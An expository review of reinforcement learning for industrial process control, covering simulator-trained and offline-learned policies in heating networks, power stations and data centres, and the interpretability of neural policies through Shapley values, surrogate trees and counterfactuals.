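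At four hours a batch, 100 batches take 17 days and 80,000 take 37 years. But during those 17 days the policy is still exploring on a working plant, and the method does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. The researchers name this as the main problem left open. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) tries to reduce the danger earlier by using a conventional batch controller to guide the policy's actions throughout the offline stage, so that the policy already behaves much like a proven controller when it is first used on the plant.

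### The heating network in Darmstadt

Few published studies have run a simulator-trained policy on real industrial equipment and compared the results with the simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such trial at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's high-temperature heating network has two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the producers and consumers of heat and has no controls. The network has to supply water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when it only heats the building. Electricity prices change through the day, so a good controller would run the two gas-fired units when electricity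 is expensive and store the surplus heat.

Every three minutes the policy chose one of three actions for each device, giving 81 possible combinations. The gas units and the boiler could be off or run at one of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank could discharge, idle or charge. The software blocked any action that would have stopped a heat-and-power unit within three hours of its start. Ordinary local controllers still ran the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer left the range from 45 to 85 °C (40 to 85 °C in building mode), the plant's control computer returned control of the network to the existing rule-based controller until the temperature was back in range.

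This fallback rule protects the equipment much better than it protects the customer, because the water can be many degrees too cold for production before the buffer reaches 45 °C.

The team built the simulator in Modelica, a language for physical models, and included the plant's own control logic. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues tested an earlier version for 24 hours. It underestimated electricity use by 13.3 per cent and gas use by 11.6 per cent. By the time of the trial, calibration had reduced the errors in total energy over two days to 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. The team trained the policy with PPO on simulated weeks, using a reward that combined operating costs with penalties for temperature deviations, frequent starts and short runs. They then compared the policy with the rule-based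 controller over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: RL | Real plant: rules | Real plant: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of a heat-and-power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
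| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18 per cent and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature, though it started the gas units far more often. On the real network, costs were 4 per cent higher than under rule-based control, and the supply temperature fell three times as far below its target. The policy ran stably throughout, but it kept only a small advantage in emissions.

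The policy also ran the network oddly. It kept the storage tank constantly active, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the temperature but made no use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest this was because the policy had no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward may have given too little weight to later savings, and the discount factor reduced their value further. However, the policy behaved the same way in the simulator, so these reasons explain why it was not better, but not why its advantage disappeared on the real network. For that, the researchers point to the simulator, where several parameters had moved during calibration to the edge of the range the engineers allowed, a sign of unresolved errors in the model or the measurements.

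A simulator error of 5 or 6 per cent could still wipe out an 18 per cent saving. The simulator can be nearly right about the two-day totals but wrong about when and where the heat flows, which affects both the supply temperature and the cost. The team validated the earlier version with the conventional controller in charge, so the test measured accuracy only when the plant runs in the familiar way. The errors may be larger under a policy that keeps switching the storage tank, because the plant then runs in different conditions.

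The test lasted only three days. The researchers could reproduce the factory's heat and electricity demand for each controller, but not the starting temperatures of the tanks, and a tank that starts hot supplies free heat during the test. Expressing costs per kilowatt-hour only partly corrects for this. The rule-based controller's cost differed by 0.5 ct/kWh between the simulated and real runs, so the 0.3 ct/kWh difference between the two controllers' real runs is weak evidence that RL cost more. The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because the rule-based controller fell short by 1.1 K in both simulation and the real plant, while the RL policy fell short by 3.5 K in only one of them.

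Transfer from simulation has gone better elsewhere. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) lists a 30-day trial in a Swiss demonstration building, where a policy trained on a neural-network simulator built to respect physical laws cut energy use by 26 to 32 per cent without loss of comfort. Heating a few rooms is simpler than coordinating gas units and storage, and mistakes have milder consequences.

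### What a simulator costs, and where it fails

Lademann and colleagues report that building and validating a detailed simulator takes substantial effort. Manufacturers often do not disclose how their equipment's internal controllers work, so engineers have to guess. Detailed models also run slowly because they combine fast switching with slow heating, which is a problem because training needs many runs. When the plant gains a component or its equipment wears, the team may have to recalibrate the model, search again for good training settings and retrain the policy.

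More calibration does not remove the most serious weakness, which is that operators keep plants away from dangerous states and so collect almost no data there. Suppose the real reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, and the example reactor actually follows

next x = 1.05x + 0.01x² − 0.5u + w.

While u = x controls the reactor, the temperature stays within about 1.1 K of setpoint. In that range the new term adds roughly a hundredth of a degree a minute, which is too small to notice among disturbances of up to half a degree. An engineer would fit the original equation, find excellent agreement, and conclude that full cooling can overcome the worst disturbance at any temperature up to 30 K above setpoint. In reality it can do so only below 10 K above setpoint, which is the safety limit. A policy trained in this simulator would learn that it can safely let the temperature approach the limit and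 then cool hard, which would leave no room for error on the real reactor.

Laboratory measurements of the reaction and physical theory can each supply some of the missing knowledge. This is the main argument for building simulators from physics rather than from operating data alone.

AI is now making such models faster to build. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that help from language models cut the time to write a building-control module from 10–20 hours to 4–6. The strongest evidence comes from *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), in which Frochte and Schmidt gave AI agents a description of a device and noisy measurements, and asked for a calibrated Modelica model built from standard physical components. Two of the 16 agents, based on Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on all four simulated devices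 in every attempt.

One of the models that passed, however, violated conservation of energy. It simulated a battery-driven motor that took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy. The model still reproduced the real motor's measurements with errors barely larger than the sensor noise, including in five experiments that no agent had seen. The agent had separately fitted two numbers that physics requires to be equal, and errors elsewhere in the model hid the difference. A simple comparison of input and output power exposed the problem. An RL algorithm trained on such a model to improve energy efficiency could learn to exploit this error. Frochte and Schmidt also found that models which fitted the data equally well diverged beyond the measured range, so AI-built simulators are also unreliable in dangerous states outside that range.

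For chemical plants the work is less advanced. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) turns process diagrams into working models in Aspen HYSYS, a commercial simulator. These models cover only steady operation, where nothing changes over time, so a policy cannot learn from them how to handle disturbances. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang and Groll (2026) connected a language model to another commercial simulator and concluded that expert oversight is still necessary because of oversimplifications and calculation errors. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) tested systems on water and other fluid networks. The best systems wrote acceptable code, but the simulated results fell well short of the reference. Letting an agent revise its code until it ran did not fix this, because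 code that runs can still describe the wrong plant.

### If the model is good, why not use MPC?

A team with a calibrated simulator already has the most expensive part of an MPC controller, so it could build the rest and skip RL training. PC-Gym shows that RL can produce a poor policy even when the simulator matches the plant exactly. The best RL policies nearly matched the perfect-model MPC controller on the stirred-tank reactor and the extraction column, but on a normalised score they were 0.21 behind it on a crystalliser and 0.58 behind on a system of four connected water tanks. These gaps overstate MPC's practical advantage, because the MPC controller could foresee disturbances, which no real controller can do.

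RL's defenders reply that a model can be good enough to simulate but too difficult for MPC to optimise at every step. The survey by Bloor and colleagues attributes this difficulty to on/off decisions, uncertainty and strong nonlinearity. In a third test by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, on an algal process with abrupt switches between growth phases, each MPC calculation took two to four minutes, while their trained policies took about 0.002 seconds. Defenders add that a policy can train on thousands of variations of the model, while a standard MPC controller plans with only one. However, more elaborate versions of MPC also allow for uncertainty.

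This reply is sound for some plants, but fast computation matters only when the controller has little time between actions. A four-minute calculation is no obstacle if the controller acts once an hour. The Darmstadt network seems a favourable case for RL because it has on/off units, storage, and 480 decisions in each daily price cycle, yet the RL policy failed to beat a set of fixed rules on the real equipment. Cheaper AI-built models would not clearly favour RL either, since they would also make MPC cheaper.

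The other defence is the saving in engineering work. Mulayim and colleagues ran an RL controller and an MPC controller for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana, without using a simulator. The RL controller learned its own model of the house from past data, whereas engineers built and tuned the MPC model by hand. RL saved 22 per cent of the energy and MPC 20 per cent, but MPC did better once the researchers took comfort into account. They concluded that RL had reduced the engineering work with some loss of model accuracy and robustness. Lademann and colleagues also plan to rely less on a detailed simulator by training their next policies on the heating network's recorded operating data.

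## Can a policy be learned from old plant records?

Many plants store years of sensor readings and control actions. Offline RL trains a policy on these records alone, so it needs neither trials on the plant nor a hand-built simulator. The records supply the transitions that an agent would otherwise collect itself, and engineers can calculate the rewards afterwards from the readings. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a PID controller or a team of operators.

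A policy learned this way can outperform everything in the records. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains that offline RL cannot learn operations that never occur in the data, but it can combine parts of recorded operations into a better one. Suppose one shift at the example reactor cools firmly when the mixture is hot but overcorrects near the setpoint, while another is steady near the setpoint but slow to react to heat. An algorithm could learn the first shift's response to high temperatures and the second's response to lower ones, but only if the records contain both.

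### What the records cannot show

Suppose instead that the old controller always applied u = 2x. An engineer who fits a model to the records finds that these two fit equally well:

next x = 1.05x − 0.5u + w

next x = 0.45x − 0.2u + w

With u = 2x, both models reduce to next x = 0.05x + w. The first model describes the real reactor, which runs away without cooling, while the second describes a reactor that cools by itself. If the mixture is 1 K too hot and the controller adds no cooling, the first model predicts that it will be 1.05 K too hot a minute later, and the second predicts 0.45 K. If the reward penalized cooling heavily enough, a policy trained on the second model would leave the real reactor almost uncooled.

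Ten years of such records would not show which model is correct, because the cooling never varies independently of the temperature. Disturbances don't help, since the controller responds to them by the same rule. Two hours of records under u = x probably would be enough, because the first model then predicts next x = 0.55x + w and the second predicts 0.25x + w. Setpoint changes also help, since they alter the cooling without first altering the temperature. The most useful records therefore often come from unusual days, when the control rule or the setpoint changed.

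Manual operation adds variety to the records, but they can mislead in another way. Suppose an operator adds half a unit of cooling before a warmer feed arrives and removes half a unit before a colder one. If the reactor starts at its setpoint each time, its temperature still rises by 0.25 K after the extra cooling and falls by 0.25 K after the reduced cooling. If the sensors do not record the feed temperature, the records make it look as if cooling heats the reactor.

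Real plants have a milder version of the same problem because they seldom leave their normal range. Park, Shim and Lee warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* that this narrow range can bias models fitted to historical data. They present offline RL as a way to avoid fitting a model. Estimating returns directly removes one source of error, but the records still contain no evidence about actions that nobody took.

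### Why the learner overrates unfamiliar actions

The algorithm tends to favour actions that are absent from the records, which makes the missing evidence more harmful. The Q-learning update described earlier values the next state by the best action available there, max Q(x′, u′), taken over all possible actions, including unrecorded ones. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and some of these estimates are too high by chance, so the maximum tends to select them.

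Suppose nine actions all have a true value of −20, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the nine estimates will be about −12.6 on average. The algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, takes that inflated estimate as the value of the state, and uses it to update the values of the states that lead there. An agent on a live plant would try the action, get a worse result than estimated, and lower its estimate. Offline training has no such correction, and repeated updates can make the error grow.

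Researchers call the underlying problem *distributional shift*. *HOFLON* (2025), which applies offline learning to plant start-ups and product grade changes, describes it as the difficulty of estimating the value of state-action combinations that are missing from the historical data. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve the problem.

### Penalising the unfamiliar, or copying the old controller

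Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimates for actions that the records do not support. Bloor and colleagues present it in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, the algorithm adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all recorded transitions, of

[Q(x, u) − (r + γ max Q(x′, u′))]² + c [log Σ exp Q(x, a) − Q(x, u)].

The first part is the squared error that ordinary Q-learning reduces. In the second part, the sum runs over every possible action a, and u is the action in the record. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one. The number c sets the strength of the penalty.

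If the network rates the recorded action at −20 and the other two possible actions in that state at −20 and −13, the second bracket is about 7. Lowering the −13 to −20 reduces the bracket to 1.1, and raising the recorded action's rating above the others reduces it further. An unfamiliar action can still get the highest rating, but only if the evidence from recorded transitions outweighs the penalty.

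CQL is "conservative" in its estimates, not in how it runs the plant. It penalises actions that are rare in the records, whether or not they are dangerous, and accepts dangerous actions that operators took often without bad results. Park and colleagues say that offline RL can guarantee, with high probability, that performance will not fall below some bound, but this guarantee covers the total reward, not the temperature. In their tests on simulated reactors, CQL combined with SAC controlled the processes better than an MPC controller whose model came from the same data.

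The simplest alternative is *behaviour cloning*, which ignores rewards and trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions. It minimises the average of (π(x) − u)², where π(x) is the policy's action in state x and u is the recorded action. On the example reactor's records, it would learn u = 2x. A clone starts from behaviour that the plant has already tolerated, but it copies the old controller's faults and has no means of improving on it. It is also reliable only where it has examples. Under u = 2x, the temperature never strays more than 0.53 K from setpoint, so the clone's response to an 8 K deviation would be a guess.

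Many methods combine imitation with value estimates. One of them, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the average of

Q(x, π(x)) − c(π(x) − u)²,

as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) sets out. It also learns two value networks and uses the lower estimate when it updates them, which reduces overrating. Suppose the operator applied u = 1 in some state, and the estimated value rises by 3 for each extra unit of cooling. With c = 3 the policy chooses u = 1.5. With c = 0.5 it chooses u = 4 and opens the valve fully. The choice of c thus decides how far the policy trusts its own estimates, and the records alone give little guidance on where to set it.

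Control can also be jerky even when a policy stays near recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) reports that TD3+BC could respond to small changes in the measured state with large changes in the action, which makes the equipment chatter. The researchers added a term to the training objective to counter this.

Whether offline RL beats cloning depends mostly on how varied the records are. Bloor and colleagues report that offline RL beat cloning in Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona's *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data*, where the policy was also trained further online. If the records all come from a single fixed rule, such as u = 2x, conservative Q-learning (CQL) with a strong enough penalty learns the same rule as cloning.

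### Judging the policy before it runs

Engineers would like to know how well a new policy will perform before they connect it to the plant. Estimating this from data that another controller produced is called *off-policy evaluation*. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

estimated return = average over episodes of [G × product over steps of π(u | x) / π_b(u | x)].

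G is the episode's observed return, π(u | x) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and π_b(u | x) is the probability that the old policy would choose it.

Suppose operators chose between low and high cooling at random, with equal probability, at each of ten decisions in a batch. The new policy would choose high cooling 80 per cent of the time. Each high choice multiplies the weight of a batch by 1.6 and each low choice by 0.4. A batch with ten high choices has a weight of 110, but only one batch in 1,024 has ten. A few batches therefore dominate the average, and 1,000 recorded batches give about as much information as 46 run under the new policy. With 100 decisions per batch, the 1,000 records would be practically useless.

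The method fails altogether for most industrial controllers because they don't choose actions at random. If the old rule was always u = 2x and the new one is u = 2.1x, the new policy has zero probability of producing the recorded action whenever the temperature is off its setpoint. Every such episode gets a weight of zero, so the estimated return is zero. Under the reward −x², zero is the best possible score, and any other rule that disagreed with the old one would also get it.

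Bloor and colleagues note that refinements of importance weighting reduce the variance but do not solve this problem. The method also assumes that the plant has not changed since the data were recorded. They conclude that off-policy evaluation needs more development before process engineers can rely on it.

Another approach, fitted Q evaluation, trains a network to predict the new policy's return from the recorded transitions. It avoids the vanishing weights but, like the learning algorithm, must estimate the value of unrecorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the measure used. On estimated long-term value, CQL's policies scored 23 per cent better than the baseline on average, and all five training runs scored at least 19 per cent better. On average immediate reward, the same policies were 114 per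 cent worse, and the runs, which differed only in their random seed, ranged from 17 per cent better to 226 per cent worse. Judged only on the first measure, CQL would have seemed dependable and the best of the three methods tested.

### Records first, then the plant

Some industrial projects use old records to get a policy to a reasonable starting point, then let it learn on the plant. In one, Park and Lee, with other colleagues, moved from simulated reactors to temperature control on an industrial dividing-wall column, a distillation column with an internal partition that lets a single vessel separate three products. According to Bloor and colleagues, the policy learned from historical records of mostly manual operation, in which the control settings changed in discrete steps, and used a recurrent network to take account of recent history.

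The training algorithm was Cal-QL, a variant of CQL that stops the penalty from pushing estimates below the return the recorded behaviour earned. This matters when learning continues on the plant. If the estimates for the recorded actions are far too low, a mediocre new action looks like an improvement, and the policy gets worse before it gets better. The survey describes a real deployment with further learning online, which implies that the policy's choices reached the column. It doesn't specify whether the policy moved the valves itself or operators moved them on its advice, how long the trial lasted, or how large any improvement was.

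Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, controlled the acidity (pH) of an open photobioreactor, an outdoor installation for growing algae. Sunlight and weather constantly disturb such a reactor. A DDPG agent first learned from trajectories produced by a PID controller, then controlled the reactor directly and was trained further each day. The researchers report better tracking of the setpoint with less control effort. Because the policy kept learning while in use, the improvement can't be credited to the old records alone.

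Bloor and colleagues describe a policy for keeping steel strip flat during rolling that learned from factory data without a simulator. It used TD3+BC with an ensemble of value networks, whose disagreement indicates where the data are sparse. They mention no trial in which the policy ran a mill or advised its operators.

### Advice in coal-fired power stations

DeepThermal (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) learned entirely from plant records and left the final decision to people. It was used in four large coal-fired power stations in China to burn coal more completely without raising emissions of nitrogen oxides. For each station, the researchers used one to two years of data from more than 700 sensors, and left out older data because the equipment had changed since. Sampling every 20 to 30 seconds gave one to two million records. After they merged similar signals, the policy observed 100 to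 170 quantities and recommended 30 to 50 settings, such as valve positions for the air supply.

DeepThermal first fits a neural-network simulator to the records, with separate blocks for grinding the coal, burning it and circulating the steam. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. Since the simulator knows only what the records contain, the algorithm checks each simulated transition twice. It adds small random errors to the simulator's input and discards the transition if the prediction changes too much. It then estimates how common that combination of state and action is in the records. If the combination is too rare, the algorithm divides its reward by

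1 + κ × (threshold − estimated familiarity),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Common combinations keep their full reward. The policy can therefore go beyond the operators' habits where the simulator seems dependable, though a simulator can be both stable and wrong, as the two models of the example reactor show.

In service, a screen showed each current setting with the recommended one below it, using colours to mark large differences, and operators made the changes by hand. In six reported tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to two hours, the largest rise in combustion efficiency from the start of the test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

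However, these were before-and-after tests with no parallel run under the old settings, and the figures are the largest gains during each test, not averages. Changes in the coal or the boiler could explain part of the gains. The tests, at an hour or two each, were also too short to show whether the gains last. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four stations, but the policy acted on the boiler only through an operator, so the safety record reflects both the operators and the policy.

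### Direct control in a data centre

The best evidence for learning from records alone comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The policy controlled air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Every five minutes it set each unit's fan speed and cold-water valve, and the software wrote these commands directly to the equipment. The training data covered 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). Conventional controllers had produced these records, so the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour.

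To compensate, the researchers built some physics into the learning. One network predicts how the room will change from one moment to the next, and a second predicts the same change backwards in time. The two predictions should be equal and opposite. Training resembles TD3+BC but also penalises actions for which they are not, which gives the policy some guidance beyond the recorded actions. Before deployment, the team chose among trained policies by evaluating them offline and inspecting their outputs without connecting them to the plant. In service, the software averaged each command with the previous four, so no single output could move a fan or valve abruptly.

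At first, the data centre's operator let the policy control only four units in each room and left the rest under PID control. After successful tests, the operator let it control six, then all 10 or 11. The table gives the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Controller and period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5–6 May | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
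| Policy on 4 or 6 units, 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| Policy on all units, 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Policy on all units, late October or November | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 per cent. The highest figures compare autumn runs with a baseline from two days in May, so they are less reliable than the May comparisons, which give 14 to 18 per cent. A longer test in Room B supports the May results. The policy ran four units for 14 days, then PID ran the same units for the next 14, and the policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

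The percentages cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves slightly further, which could shift some work to the chillers that supply the water. The researchers found no noticeable change in pump frequency or water temperature when the policy took over, but those readings are only an indirect check on the chillers' energy use. In Room B, the May saving was about 5.5 kW, just under 1 per cent of the electricity used by the servers and cooling units together.

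Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the researchers recorded no violation of the 25 °C limit in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. This is evidence that violations are unlikely under the conditions that arose. The reward penalised high temperatures, but nothing in the training made a violation impossible.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. The team compared several methods on a small test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, under a stricter limit of 22 °C. The team's own method never exceeded the limit. CQL saved energy but controlled temperature poorly, despite its conservative estimates.

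With both systems, engineers can retrain the policy every few months on new data to keep up with changes in the equipment. The new records can also fill some of the gaps in the old ones, because they show how the plant responds to a different rule. On the example reactor, records from a period under u = 2x and a later one under u = x would together rule out the model in which the reactor cools by itself, even though neither period included a deliberate experiment.

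## Why do engineers distrust policies they cannot read, and does explanation help?

A neural-network policy is a list of numbers, whether it learned in a simulator or from old records. The compressed-air controller in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, for example, has two layers of 128 neurons, with 16,384 numbers linking one layer to the other. Nobody can tell what one of these numbers does by looking at it. A PID controller has three numbers to tune, and engineers know from long practice what happens when they raise or lower each one.

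### What people need from a controller

Operators need to predict what a controller will do. For example, under the rule u = x, a reactor that is 3 K too hot gets 3 units of extra cooling. If it gets only 1 unit, the operator knows that a sensor, the valve or the controller has failed. When a neural network controls the reactor, the operator can't easily tell a fault from an unusual but correct decision.

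When a controller performs poorly, engineers have to find out why, but at the ETA factory the developers could only suggest possible reasons for their policy's odd use of the storage tank. Engineers also have to retune controllers when the plant changes. If deposits cut the effect of each unit of cooling from 0.5 to 0.3 K, changing u = x to u = 1.67x restores the old response. A neural network has no single number that sets how strongly it cools, so engineers usually retrain it and repeat all the tests.

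Operators sometimes have to take over from the policy. If the example reactor is 8 K above setpoint and the operator switches to manual with no extra cooling, the temperature passes the limit within five minutes, which leaves little time to work out what the policy was doing and why.

Someone is also accountable for what the policy does. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators.

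### Badgwell's five requirements

The control engineer Thomas Badgwell turned such needs into a checklist. In his conference talk *A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, he proposed that an industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. The talk's abstract doesn't define these terms, but control engineers would usually understand them as follows.

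An *intelligent* controller uses knowledge of the process, including what is about to happen, to choose good actions. Neural policies do best on this requirement. The compressed-air policy, for instance, raises output when it receives a forecast of higher demand.

A *consistent* controller responds to the same situation in the same way. A trained network with no random element does this, but the training process is much less consistent. In the warehouse study described earlier, changing only the random seed could result in a very poor policy instead of a good one.

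An *offset-free* controller returns the process exactly to setpoint, even under a constant disturbance. In the example reactor, holding x at 0 requires u = 1 when w stays at 0.5, and u = −1 when w stays at −0.5. A policy that observes only the temperature gives a single output at x = 0, so it can't do both, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains. It needs memory or an extra input, such as the accumulated error that a PID controller's integral term uses.

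*Nominal stability* means that the controlled process settles down if the plant behaves exactly like the engineers' model. For the rule u = Kx, engineers can find the range of K that achieves this with a line of algebra. Standard RL training does not check for stability, and simulations test only the starting points that somebody tries. Formal proof can establish stability for some networks, which gives engineers a reason to trust them without understanding how the network chooses its actions.

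A *flexible* controller lets engineers change a setpoint, a limit or the available equipment without a redesign. In an MPC controller, engineers can lower the reactor's limit from 10 K to 8 K by editing one number, but they have to retrain a network that was trained with a 10 K limit, unless the limit was one of its inputs.

Badgwell concluded that deep RL is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. He saw more promise in using it to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets, and manage plant-wide disturbances such as weather. These uses avoid some of the weaknesses above. For example, a policy that tunes a PID controller can rely on the controller's integral term to remove offset.

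### How much of the distrust has anyone measured?

Researchers often treat distrust of unreadable policies as an established fact. Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, call for better interpretability, and *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Process Control in Industry 4.0* (2024) lists the lack of it among the main obstacles to adoption. Both review technical papers, so they mostly reflect what researchers believe plants need. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* asserts that an operator who distrusts a system will disable it.

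There is more direct evidence about MPC. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, reports that operators used to single loops can find advanced control hard to follow, and may switch it off when they don't understand or trust its actions. The review also describes a study in which operators lost trust in a model because they often noticed that its predictions did not match the actual state of the batteries. It suggests that the operators may not have known the model's limitations, and that longer use might help. But these operators had a sensible reason to lose trust, since the model was wrong, and this has little to do with whether they could read it.

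*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports interviews with people in different roles at REHAU, an international chemical-industry company, about a planned assistant for machine operators. The pilot plant, in Germany, makes edge bands, the strips that cover the edges of furniture boards. The interviews took place before the assistant's final design, so they record what staff expected to need, not how they reacted to a working system.

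Acceptance also depends on more than understanding. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), which discusses control rooms, lists perceived usefulness, ease of use, social influence, compatibility with existing technology, perceived risk and anxiety alongside trust. Staff might therefore accept a policy they cannot read if it removes enough tedious work. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes such work at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where operators at one purification tower were still repeatedly adjusting valves by hand in 2022, before a learned policy took over.

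Plant staff may reject learned policies because they can't read them, but none of this work tests the idea. A proper test would give operators two controllers that perform equally well, one readable and one not, and record how often they switch each one off.

### Explaining a network after training

*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* distinguishes *interpretable* models, which people can understand as they stand, from *explainable* approaches, for which a separate algorithm can generate a reasonable explanation. Many such algorithms exist; *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers more than 250 papers.

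A common choice is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Here the inputs to the network are the team and its output is the winnings. The contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j, and n is the number of inputs. The term f(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. φⱼ is therefore the average change in the output when input j switches from its baseline to its actual value, over every order in which the inputs could switch.

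Suppose the example reactor's policy also observes d, the number of degrees by which the feed is warmer than normal, and the network computes u = x + d + 0.5xd. The reactor is 2 K too hot and the feed is 1 degree too warm, so u = 4. To find each input's contribution, we start both at a baseline of zero and change them to their actual values one at a time. The reactor temperature adds 2 to u if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, so its contribution is the average, 2.5. The feed temperature adds 1 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, so its contribution is 1.5. The two contributions add up to 4.

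Each input's calculated contribution depends on the baseline. If the reactor usually runs 2 K hot and the engineer uses that as the baseline, the temperature contributes nothing and the feed contributes 2, even though the policy, state and action haven't changed. The number of input sets also doubles with each extra input, so for large networks engineers use approximations such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

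The compressed-air study shows how engineers might use these values. Its simulator models a tool factory's two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, with about 5 cubic metres of storage. On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller by keeping the pressure lower, and the pressure stayed under the 8-bar limit. The published reward penalises pressure above a reference value but not below it, so an engineer would also want to know how low the pressure fell.

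To examine the policy, the researchers fixed the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and varied the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the policy increased output as demand rose, with jumps where it brought in another compressor. The researchers then measured how strongly the output responded to a small change in each input over 800 random states. They also calculated SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 random states as the baseline. Pressure was the most important input by both measures, usually followed by the first demand forecast.

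*Surrogate trees* explain the whole policy instead of single decisions. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules, such as "if the temperature is more than 3 K too high, open the valve fully". *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a presentation on vehicle control, describes how to build a surrogate tree. Engineers train a network with RL, record its actions in many sampled states, and use supervised learning to fit a tree of limited size to those records.

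A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would happen if the policy acted differently. If an operator asks why the policy is cooling a reactor that is 6 K too hot, a simulator can show that without extra cooling the reactor would pass its temperature limit in 11 minutes. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers such questions in plain language. Five language-model agents identify the explanation the user wants, write and check any code it needs, and describe the resulting graphs. The researchers tried the system on a simulation of four connected water tanks.

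A user can ask Kim and colleagues' system what would happen if the policy acted more cautiously. The system then replaces each action with

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action),

where a cautious policy has α between 0 and 1. If the original policy raises the cooling from 0 to 4 and holds it there, α = 0.5 gives 2, then 3, then 3.5. A user can also ask for a comparison with an entirely different controller, such as a simple on-off rule. The system can break down the expected return as well, to show which part of the reward the policy expects to earn and when.

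Some counterfactuals change the state instead of the action, for example "the policy would have used less cooling at 2 K". AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with researcher Jasmina Gajcin, points out that the alternative state must be reachable from the real one. Even at full cooling, the example reactor takes three minutes to go from 6 K to below 2 K, so this explanation gives the operator nothing to act on immediately.

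### Do the explanations match what the network computes?

Different methods can rank the same inputs differently because they measure different things, so an engineer has to know what each one measures. In one version of the compressed-air system, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor above the first demand forecast, while the sensitivity measure ranked that forecast above every compressor load. Both rankings can be correct. Suppose the rule u = 2.1x controls the example reactor and the temperature is 5 K too high. The valve is already fully open, so a small change in temperature has no effect and the sensitivity is zero. The Shapley value is still 4, because the temperature accounts for all the extra cooling.

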